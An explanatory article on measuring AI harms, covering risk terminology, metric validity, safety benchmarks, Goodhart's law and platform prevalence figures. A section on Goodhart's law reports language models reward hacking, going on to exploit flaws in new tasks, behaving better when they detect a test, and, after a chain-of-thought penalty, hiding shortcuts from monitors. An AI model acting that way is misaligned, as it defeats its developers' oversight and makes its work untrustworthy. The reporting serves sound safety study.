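# Metrics for Estimating the Harms of AI Systems and Acting on Them

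## Harm, hazard, risk and indicator

Harm metrics for AI systems are numbers that people use to estimate how much damage a system does or might do, and to decide when to intervene. A company may track the share of conversations in which its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Researchers count reported accidents. Before releasing a model, a laboratory may test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety, chemical plants and banking, which use the words in slightly different ways. To keep the terms distinct, this section uses an invented example of a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses, such as how much fever syrup a parent can give a four-year-old.

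### Five words that come apart

*Harm* is an actual adverse effect on people, property, institutions or the environment, such as a child being sick all night because the parent followed a wrong answer. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write international product standards, limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, use a wider definition, "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. This covers a person refused a loan by a biased model, whom the ISO/IEC definition leaves out. Harms are harder to count under the wider definition. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify afterwards (a broken arm, lost income), from intangible harm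 such as distress, where reasonable people often disagree about whether it occurred.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that could lead to harm. A chatbot that gives wrong doses for a medicine is in a hazardous state even before anyone takes one. ISO/IEC define the word more broadly, as any potential source of harm, which would include the medicine itself. The narrower definition suits developers better because they can change their system but not the medicine.

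A hazard may harm nobody. The parent may check the leaflet, spot the mistake and measure out the right amount. Hoffmann and Frase call this a near-miss if harm was imminent, and use "harm event" only when harm definitely occurred.

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm to occur, here the number of conversations about doses. *Severity* is how bad a harm is for those who suffer it. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity. ISO/IEC split the likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the chatbot that gives a short multiplication:

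expected illnesses = dose conversations × share with a wrong dose × share of those users who take it × share of those who fall ill

Suppose the developer releases an update that halves the error rate, and the better product attracts four times as much use.

| Per month (invented figures) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dose conversations | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Answers with a wrong dose | 1% = 1,000 | 0.5% = 2,000 |
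| Users who take the wrong dose | 5% of those = 50 | 5% of those = 100 |
| Users who fall ill | 10% of those = 5 | 10% of those = 10 |
| Illnesses per 100,000 conversations | 5 | 2.5 |

The developer can truthfully report that the risk per conversation has halved, even though twice as many people fall ill. A parent deciding whether to trust the next answer needs the rate, while a poison centre planning its staff needs the total. Neither number shows whether the country is worse off, because without the 300,000 extra conversations people might have relied on guesses or bad websites. The table also counts every illness equally, whether it is a night of nausea or liver failure.

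Developers can control exposure directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for comparing companies' danger limits, ranks ways of releasing a model with strong hacking abilities by how much each reduces exposure. In its ranking, only internal use falls clearly below the level of harm the proposal treats as acceptable.

No product is free of all risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Someone therefore has to decide what is tolerable. An organisation's *risk tolerance* is the level of risk it has decided not to exceed. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer that developers state it as probability times severity per unit of time. For the chatbot, it might be one expected hospital admission a year.

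### From component to harm

Rismani and colleagues arrange several of these terms in a chain borrowed from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions among technical parts, people and organisations. The chain starts with a *component*, which can be the data, the model, its output, the exchange between user and output, or the system as a whole. A component has *attributes*, which are observable properties, and a *measure* puts a number on one of them. A *criterion* is the standard for judging whether the attribute is within safe bounds. An attribute outside those bounds can signal a hazard, which can lead to harm.

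| Link | In the dose chatbot | What someone could count |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The written answer | Answers about doses, by medicine and language |
| Attribute | Correctness of the dose for the patient's age and weight | Answers that state a dose definite enough to check |
| Measure | Share of 2,000 test questions with a wrong dose | Wrong answers in the test set |
| Criterion | No more than 0.5% wrong | Medicines for which the chatbot exceeds the limit |
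| Hazard | The public version gives wrong doses too often | Wrong doses per 100,000 real dose conversations |
| Harm | A user takes the wrong dose and falls ill | Illnesses, hospital admissions, deaths |

A system's *defect rate* is the share of a fixed set of test cases that it fails. The *prevalence* of a failure is the share of all real uses in which it occurs. The two can differ widely if, for example, the test set contains mostly questions about rare medicines and the public asks mostly about fever syrup.

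The criterion determines what follows from a measurement. An error rate of 0.8% is neither good nor bad until someone has decided how much error is too much. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only about a quarter of the measures they reviewed.

Harm can also occur when every component works as intended. Suppose the chatbot states the correct adult dose, and the parent, who never mentioned a child, gives that dose to one. Counting wrong answers would miss this case. To detect it, the developer would have to examine the interaction between the user and the chatbot, for instance by counting the times the chatbot gives a dose without first asking the patient's age.

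### Metrics, KPIs, KRIs and KCIs

A *metric* is a defined procedure that yields a number, with its unit, population and period stated. "One per cent wrong" is not yet a metric. "The percentage of dose answers shown to users in June that contradicted the official leaflet" is close to one, once somebody has settled who does the checking. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, a manual from the US standards agency NIST, reserve the word for values that an organisation uses to track progress and make decisions against a target. Most organisations then pick out a few metrics as "key" indicators, of three kinds:

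- A *key performance indicator* (KPI) is a metric by which an organisation judges whether it is meeting a goal. For the chatbot: the share of dose questions it answers correctly, against a goal of 99.5% by the end of the year.
- A *key risk indicator* (KRI) stands in for the level of a risk. For the chatbot: the error rate on medicines for which a small overdose is dangerous.
- A *key control indicator* (KCI) stands in for how well a safeguard works. If a filter compares each answer with a medicines database, the KCI could be the share of wrong doses that the filter blocks.

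KRIs and KCIs are *proxies*, measurable quantities that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* applies both to the most capable AI models. A typical KRI in the framework is a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a typical KCI is the number of interactions per month in which users bypass the model's safeguards. Once the KRI reaches a set threshold, the KCI must meet its own threshold to keep the risk within the tolerance.

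The same number can be a control indicator, a performance indicator and a risk indicator. *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), the Institute of Operational Risk's guidance for risk managers, gives the example of the number of trades that a bank has made but not yet confirmed with the other party. For the staff who confirm trades, this is a control indicator. The dealers can read it as a performance indicator, because it reflects their errors. For the staff who settle the trades, it is a risk indicator, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail. The number of answers the chatbot's filter blocks each day can also be read in more than one way. If it rises, a manager who sees only the count cannot tell whether the filter has improved or the model has got worse.

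Indicators can also be *leading*, meaning they change before harm occurs, or *lagging*, meaning they count harm that has already occurred. One leading indicator for the chatbot is the number of days new dosing advice takes to reach the filter's database, because a filter with outdated doses will let errors through before anyone falls ill. A lagging indicator is the number of calls to poison centres in which the caller names the chatbot.

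The case for using both leading and lagging indicators comes from industries where accidents are rare and very large. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) advises chemical plants to set one of each for every critical safeguard, which it calls "dual assurance". Often only chance determines whether a failure ends in a minor mishap or a catastrophe, so a clean accident record is weak evidence that the safeguards work. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) discusses the standard example, the oil company BP, and quotes the Baker panel's finding that BP's reliance on after-the-fact indicators had impaired its ability to detect deterioration. But Hopkins also thinks the panel sometimes confused this fault with watching the wrong danger. Figures on workers' slips and falls are poor evidence about explosions, however early they arrive. Similarly,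 complaints about the chatbot's tone are poor evidence about its doses.

The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Health and Safety Executive counts any failure of an important safeguard as lagging, even if nobody was hurt. It would therefore count a wrong dose that gets past the filter and that the user ignores as lagging, while the definition above makes it leading because it comes before harm.

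### What makes an indicator actionable

An indicator is *actionable* when a change in its value requires a particular person to do a particular thing. It therefore needs a precise definition, a stated denominator, an owner, a stated action and a *threshold* (the value at which that action must follow). Its value must also respond to changes the developer makes. Schroeder and colleagues recommend recording much of this for every measure, with fields for scope, formula, target, frequency, data source and responsible parties.

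The chatbot's wrong-dose rate can meet all these conditions. Each week two pharmacists read a random sample of 2,000 dose answers and mark as wrong any that exceeds the official maximum by more than 10%. The denominator is dose answers shown to users. If one conversation in fifty concerns doses, dividing by all conversations instead would make an error rate of 1% look like 0.02%. The head of medical content is responsible for the rate and must find the cause within two days if it exceeds 0.5%. Above 1%, the chatbot stops stating doses for the affected medicines. The rate also responds to the developer's work, since a model that looks up doses in a database should make fewer errors the following week.

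Two thresholds are better than one here. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposal for firms that use generative AI, sets an outer threshold at the minimum level a firm can accept and an inner one at the level where it can expand use without extra controls. If a result falls between them, the firm may go ahead only under conditions such as closer review. The business owner, the model owner and the risk staff agree on both values before they see any results, which makes the thresholds harder to change afterwards. Sampling error can still leave the result unclear. If the pharmacists find 15 wrong answers in 2,000, the observed rate is 0.75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2% and so includes both thresholds. In that case, *EnterpriseVal* calls for more samples instead of a decision.

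Thresholds also have to suit the people who respond to them. The Institute of Operational Risk recommends collecting at least six months of data before setting any, and warns that thresholds set too tight cause repeated false alarms, which lead staff to ignore the alerts. It says every breach should lead to a plan with an owner and a completion date.

A monthly "medical safety score" of 87 out of 100, averaged over tests of politeness, accuracy and refusals, would not show where the other 13 points were lost. More polite answers could hide more dosing errors, and nobody would have to act if the score fell to 86. Published safety policies contain similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for promising "rigorous security protocols" without defining "rigorous". That developer also scores its risks out of 64 before and after safeguards, and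 the paper suggests setting a level that the score after safeguards must stay below.

An actionable indicator can still mislead. The Institute of Operational Risk cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The chatbot's developer could cut the wrong-dose rate to zero by making the chatbot refuse every question about doses, but some parents would then guess the dose.

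A precise, well-documented number can also fail solely because it isn't responsive enough. Suppose that hospitals in the chatbot's country admit 3,000 people a month for medicine poisoning. This count is much closer to harm than anything in the developer's logs. But it would vary by about 50 from month to month by chance, so nobody could detect the difference if the developer prevented five of the ten illnesses in the earlier table.

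The central difficulty in measuring the harms of AI is that the easiest data to collect are about the model, while the harm happens in people's lives. A developer can run 2,000 test questions overnight, but it does not see the parent measure out the syrup. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a provider's internal data can help it assess how likely harm is, while severity requires evidence from outside. Even when an illness is known, its cause must be established, since Hoffmann and Frase count it as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the system's behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues note that it is natural to use whatever data are already available, and for an AI developer those are data about outputs. Each step from the patient back towards the model makes a metric cheaper and quicker to produce, but adds an assumption.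 The developer can infer illnesses from the wrong-dose rate only if it knows what share of users act on the answers, and conversation logs usually end before users act.

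## Whether a metric measures the harm it is named for

The developer of the dose chatbot cannot count sick children, so it counts wrong answers. Psychologists and political scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence and ideology, which nobody can observe directly, and they have developed a set of methods called measurement theory to deal with it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to computer systems. It calls the thing someone wants to measure a *construct*, and the procedure that produces a number for it an *operationalisation*. Harmfulness is a construct, and the share of answers that a toxicity classifier flags is one possible operationalisation of it.

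Every operationalisation rests on assumptions, some of them easy to overlook. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Universal Credit, a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a rolling one-month window. The system assumed that a month contains only one payday, so a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

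### Reliability and validity

A measure is *reliable* if it gives similar results for similar inputs. The usual check is to measure the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year. In other cases, a different score may reflect a real change. If a chatbot's error rate doubles overnight, the test may be unreliable, or the model may have been replaced with a new version.

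*Construct validity* is the degree to which a metric captures the concept it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, links the two ideas to two kinds of error. Random error makes a measure unreliable, while systematic error makes it invalid. A simple equation shows the difference:

measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

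Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's dose answers are wrong, but the pharmacists check them against an outdated leaflet and miss three errors in ten. With 2,000 answers, they would find about 0.7% wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, which includes the true rate. With 200,000 answers, the interval would shrink to between 0.66% and 0.74%, and the developer would be more confident in an estimate that is still too low.

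No single test establishes validity, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. They distinguish seven aspects of validity, and the table applies each one to the chatbot.

| Aspect of validity | Question | For the chatbot's wrong-dose rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A month with no errors at all would be suspicious |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It misses correct adult doses that parents give to children |
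| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | A hospital's own review should find a similar rate |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Curt answers should not count as wrong more often than polite ones with the same dose |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not part of it? | Medicines with high error rates should lead to more poison-centre calls |
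| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what people know about the construct? | Errors should be more common where the dose depends on weight |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | The chatbot may start refusing questions that it could answer |

### A fairness metric that passes while the harm continues

American health systems use software to choose which patients get extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a tempting proxy because every insurer already records it, but it also depends on whether a patient can get to a doctor.

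One common fairness metric measures whether a model predicts equally well for different groups. The invented figures below show how a model can score perfectly on it and still deny help to the people who need it.

| Invented figures | Group with good access to care | Group with poor access to care |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per chronic condition | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Predicted cost of a patient with four conditions | $6,000 | $4,000 |
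| Actual cost of that patient | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Prediction error | $0 | $0 |
| Extra help, if the cut-off is $6,000 | Yes | No |
| Conditions a patient needs to qualify | 4 | 6 |

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a health care algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues had found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

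Several of the checks in the earlier table would have missed the problem. The scores looked plausible because expensive patients usually are ill, and they would have agreed well with the scores of a second algorithm that also predicted costs. The researchers found the fault by testing predictive validity. They compared the scores with patients' health, which the algorithm had not been predicting. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

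Better data cannot settle every dispute about whether a metric measures what it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. One person may think a fair system is equally accurate for everyone, and another that it gives equally sick people equal help. They argue that many technical disputes about fairness metrics are disagreements about values, and that developers should say which idea of fairness they are measuring. Similarly, a developer has to decide whether distress counts as harm before asking whether a metric captures it.

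### What the existing measures cover

Health costs are one weak proxy among many. Rismani and colleagues built the chain from component to harm, described in the previous section, to sort the measures in the research literature. They searched two large computing databases for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, then added papers from citations and experts' suggestions. They included peer-reviewed papers that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system follows one of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy or dignity, but excluded robots and other embodied systems. The final collection contained 791 measures from 257 papers.

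About 90% of the measures concerned four principles: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). The other seven principles, including dignity and the avoidance of harm, made up the rest. Most measures assessed the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), while 25.4% assessed the interaction between the output and the user. These last three shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several components.

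Rismani and colleagues also recorded which hazard each measure could reveal, and which type of harm the hazard might lead to.

| Type of harm | Measures | Hazards that researchers measure | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal: damage to relations, privacy, agency or well-being | 231 | Attackers can identify people or extract their data; users rely on the system too much or feel powerless; users see offensive content | Share of a model's completions that contain offensive language |
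| Social system: large-scale effects on society | 205 | Users cannot understand the system, or its explanations mislead them; it consumes too much energy | Estimated carbon emissions |
| Allocative: lost money or opportunities | 198 | Some groups get fewer good outcomes or more errors; users see decisions as unjust | Ratio of loan approval rates between groups |
| Representational: demeaning or erasing social groups | 104 | Groups are missing from data or outputs; models learn stereotypes; outputs do not fit users' identities | Strength of stereotyped word associations |
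| Quality of service: worse performance for some groups | 53 | The model is less accurate or less useful for some users | Precision for each group |

The names on the left are much broader than the hazards beside them. Every measure of social system harm dealt with lost information or the environment, and none with political, cultural or economic damage. None of the interpersonal measures dealt with violence that technology makes easier. A company that chose its metrics from this literature could report a good result on "social system harm" because users understood its explanations, even if its product was disrupting an election. Sorting the measures involves judgement, and the researchers generally followed each paper's description of its own measure.

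The review's most serious finding is that predictive validity went untested. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced, the kind of comparison that exposed the health algorithm. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, even though many of these harms build up slowly.

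Few papers discussed what value of a measure would be acceptable, even for the quarter of measures that had an explicit criterion. Practitioners therefore fall back on rules of thumb, such as the rule that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's rate. If a bank approves 50% of loan applications from the most advantaged group, it should approve at least 40% of those from the disadvantaged group. The threshold is the same whether the decision concerns a loan or a newsletter, so it doesn't reflect how much harm a rejection does.

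### What is wrong with safety benchmarks

That search stopped in August 2023, so it missed most of the tests that researchers have since written for chatbots. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines 210 safety benchmarks, including many of the newer ones. A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and say their counts indicate trends more than exact quantities, but the trends are strong.

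Their first complaint is that the benchmarks' coverage is too narrow. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for known problems with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts that have caused failures before. Another 33 search for new forms of known problems, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one succeeds. Only two look for failures nobody had anticipated. And 68% use isolated questions and answers, so they miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

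The second problem is how the benchmarks score harm. In 79% of them, the only or main result is the share of cases that a model passes or fails. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Papers also tend to call a failure rate a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, although it only measures how often a model fails on prompts that somebody chose.

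Yu and colleagues' third criticism is about validity. They describe many benchmarks as proxies of proxies. A researcher first turns an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduces the model's answers to a number such as the refusal rate. At either step, the measure may stop reflecting harm. For example, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the two are related. Only 38% of the benchmarks base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

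The paper makes ten recommendations to benchmark designers. To improve coverage, it recommends that they list what their benchmarks leave out, search in more open-ended ways, and test for weaknesses known to other machine-learning researchers. To keep results comparable, they should record the exact model version, prompts and grading instructions. They should also use real conversations, say whose values define harm, and revise their tests with the people affected.

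The most concrete proposal combines test results with exposure:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Yu and colleagues illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 of all requests |
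|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column applies the formula to the paper's inputs. The paper prints different results for the last two categories, but they do not follow from its formula. When exposure is included, the result for sexual content is six times the next highest, while violence looks like the weakest category if only refusals are counted. The method assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which tend to be more blatant. It also treats every answer as a failure, although some questions about violence should be answered.

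In a second illustration, Yu and colleagues tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave responses below the "good" level 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the study put that model's share of use at 59% and the Anthropic model's at 3%. Yu and colleagues say the burden doesn't estimate how many teenagers came to harm or how likely harm was. The grading is also uncertain. A language model graded the responses and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, a sample so small that the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 88%.

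### Goodhart's law and three ways to lower a number

A valid metric can become invalid once people have a reason to improve the score. This is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975. Central banks had set targets for monetary measures that moved with inflation, and the relationship had usually broken down afterward. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that the law is an especially serious problem for AI, because training a model means adjusting it to do well on some measure, which makes that measure a target from the start.

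They cite a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four reasons why a proxy fails under pressure, and each of them could affect the dose chatbot:

- Part of any score is luck. If the developer tests twenty versions and releases the best, that version will probably do worse in use than it did in the test.
- A relationship can change at extremes. Refusing a few dangerous questions may prevent illness, even though refusing every question would not.
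- Correlation is not causation. Accurate answers may often cite a leaflet, yet adding citations will not correct a wrong dose.
- Other people may game the measure. A contractor whose pay depends on a low error rate may choose easy questions for the test.

An organisation, or a model in training, can improve a number in three ways without reducing harm. England's emergency departments provide examples of all three. In the 2000s the government put hospitals under heavy pressure to see emergency patients within four hours.

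The first way is *optimising the proxy*. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations so that they could move staff to the emergency department. Waiting times there could fall, but the patients whose operations were cancelled would be worse off. The published waiting times would be accurate, so an auditor would find the problem only by checking for cancelled operations as well.

*Hiding the failure* makes the figure itself misleading. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain all of a 21-point gap. The best defence is an independent source of data. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can create the same kind of gap, even if the developer is honest.

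Hospitals also *redefined the metric* by putting stretchers in corridors and calling them "beds", which let them report that patients had a bed. Changes in what a platform labels as a violation can likewise distort a trend, a problem that comes up again with Meta's figures. The remedy is to keep a record of each definition and calculate old and new periods in the same way.

AI training mostly produces the first kind of failure. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules of its training allowed it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which language models that had learned to exploit flaws in one task went on to exploit flaws in new tasks. More capable models did so more often.

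### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

A case at Google shows how optimising a proxy can hide the failure it is meant to detect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another program read it, to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, is a solution that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as code that passes the tests because it contains the expected answers.

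Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training:

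- Wording related to shortcuts fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the true number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. This is a rough estimate because suspicious features are themselves a proxy for shortcuts.

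Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The wording appeared about as often throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since models often find more of them as training goes on. Dragan and Popa cite the case in support of Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning, training optimised that text directly, which made it much less useful as a warning.

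Google is not the only company to have made this mistake. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, reports that a similar error affected about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.)

### The case for keeping metrics

Few critics of metrics want to abolish them, and the health algorithm shows why. Doctors and managers used it for years on millions of patients, but only measurement revealed how badly it served some of them. The remedy was a better target, which researchers could test with more measurements. People who rely on impressions can be biased too, and their bias is harder to check.

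Another response is to optimise less hard. Thomas and Uminsky mention a proposal for "quantilizers", systems that choose at random among options, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Such a system is less likely to choose an option that scores well only because of a flaw in the measure. But the method gives up some performance, and it works only if the options are reasonably safe.

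Thomas and Uminsky recommend that organisations use several metrics at once, combine numbers with qualitative accounts, and involve the people whom a system affects. The Google case is a useful test of all three recommendations, although Thomas and Uminsky wrote well before it happened.

*Several metrics* together revealed the problem. Google compared the fall in suspicious wording with the features of the solutions, and saw that the fall was not the improvement it seemed to be. The second metric helped only because it did not depend on the reasoning; five different counts of suspicious words would all have fallen together. Averaging the measures into one safety score would also have been a mistake, since a 61% improvement in one could easily outweigh a 26% deterioration in the other. If Google had then penalised the suspicious features too, the model might have learned to avoid them while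 still taking shortcuts, so at least one good measure has to stay out of training.

*Qualitative accounts* might have caught it, depending on what people read. An engineer who read only the reasoning would have seen the same misleading improvement that the word count showed. One who compared the reasoning with the finished code could have noticed a shortcut that the reasoning never mentioned, and perhaps worked out how the model was doing it. Reading is better for explaining a problem than for showing how common it is, because a rare problem is easy to miss without reading many solutions. If one solution in a hundred contained an unmentioned shortcut, an engineer who read fifty at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing none.

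*Involving affected people* would probably not have caught it, because the run was small and internal and no customer used the result. Programmers who rely on such models could have helped earlier by telling Google which shortcuts cause them trouble. They might also notice bad code after a release. Involving patients would have mattered more for the health algorithm. A patient who skips appointments because she cannot take time off work knows that her low medical bills do not mean she is well.

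## Rates of harmful behaviour in everyday use

A company estimates the prevalence of an event by sampling real uses, users or views and having a grader (a person, a classifier or a language model) decide for each item whether the event occurred. Social media companies use this method to find out how often people see posts that break their rules. Chatbot developers use it to estimate how often people in crisis turn to a model and how often the model responds badly.

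### How Meta counts harmful views

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates what percentage of content views show something its rules forbid. Meta's *Prevalence*, the company's description of the method, defines the metric as follows:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Meta samples views, and reviewers label whether the post in each one breaks the rules. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta publishes the share of views that break the rules as a 95% confidence interval. If the figure for nudity is 0.18% to 0.20%, roughly 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed nudity that the rules forbid.

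Meta counts views rather than posts because a post can reach a million people or nobody. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts in a day, ten of which break the rules. Nobody sees nine of those, but the tenth gets 100,000 of the day's million views. Violations then make up 1% of posts but 10% of views. Deleting the nine unseen posts would cut the share of posts that break the rules to about 0.1% without reducing the number of times people saw a violation.

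Counting views has drawbacks too. Meta assumes that impact is proportional to the number of views, so one person who sees fifty violent videos counts the same as fifty people who each see one. The metric leaves out private messages on Messenger and Instagram, where a lot of harassment could take place.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists three notable changes in the first half of 2026:

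| Share of views | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence can also change when users' experience does not. In late 2025 the figure for nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that prevalence only "appeared to increase", because it had improved reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. The ranges account for sampling error but not for changes in labelling, so the lack of overlap between them does not show that Instagram users were seeing more nudity.

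Meta had already given the same explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), and for most of the increases it described in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If the newly trained reviewers are right, the older figures were too low. Meta has also revised its published figure for violent content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% of views to about 0.07%, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

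The fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Meta said in March that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, and the fall appeared in the next report. Meta attributes the fall to better enforcement. That may well be correct, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the new labelling method. Meta could find out by relabelling an old sample with the new method.

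A platform can also lower prevalence by deleting every doubtful post. Meta therefore publishes a second metric, which Meta's *Precision* defines as the share of enforcement actions that were correct. In mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the share of refusals that were justified.

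### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Outsiders can't sample private chatbot conversations, so they depend on the developer to check them for harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were at first looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

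OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column below shows those figures multiplied by the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
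| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding them would count those users more than once. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says that "millions of people" each week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. On these figures, the number could be from 1.2 million, if both groups are the same people, to 2.4 million, if nobody is in both.

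The two percentages in the first row differ partly because OpenAI counted different things. The 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations included *explicit* signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% is the share of messages that contained *explicit or implicit* signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Rates also differ in their denominators, which may be messages or users. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each in a week, and 50 of the 100,000 messages mention suicide. That is 0.05% of messages. If 50 people wrote one such message each, 5% of users mentioned suicide, but if one person wrote all 50, only 0.1% did.

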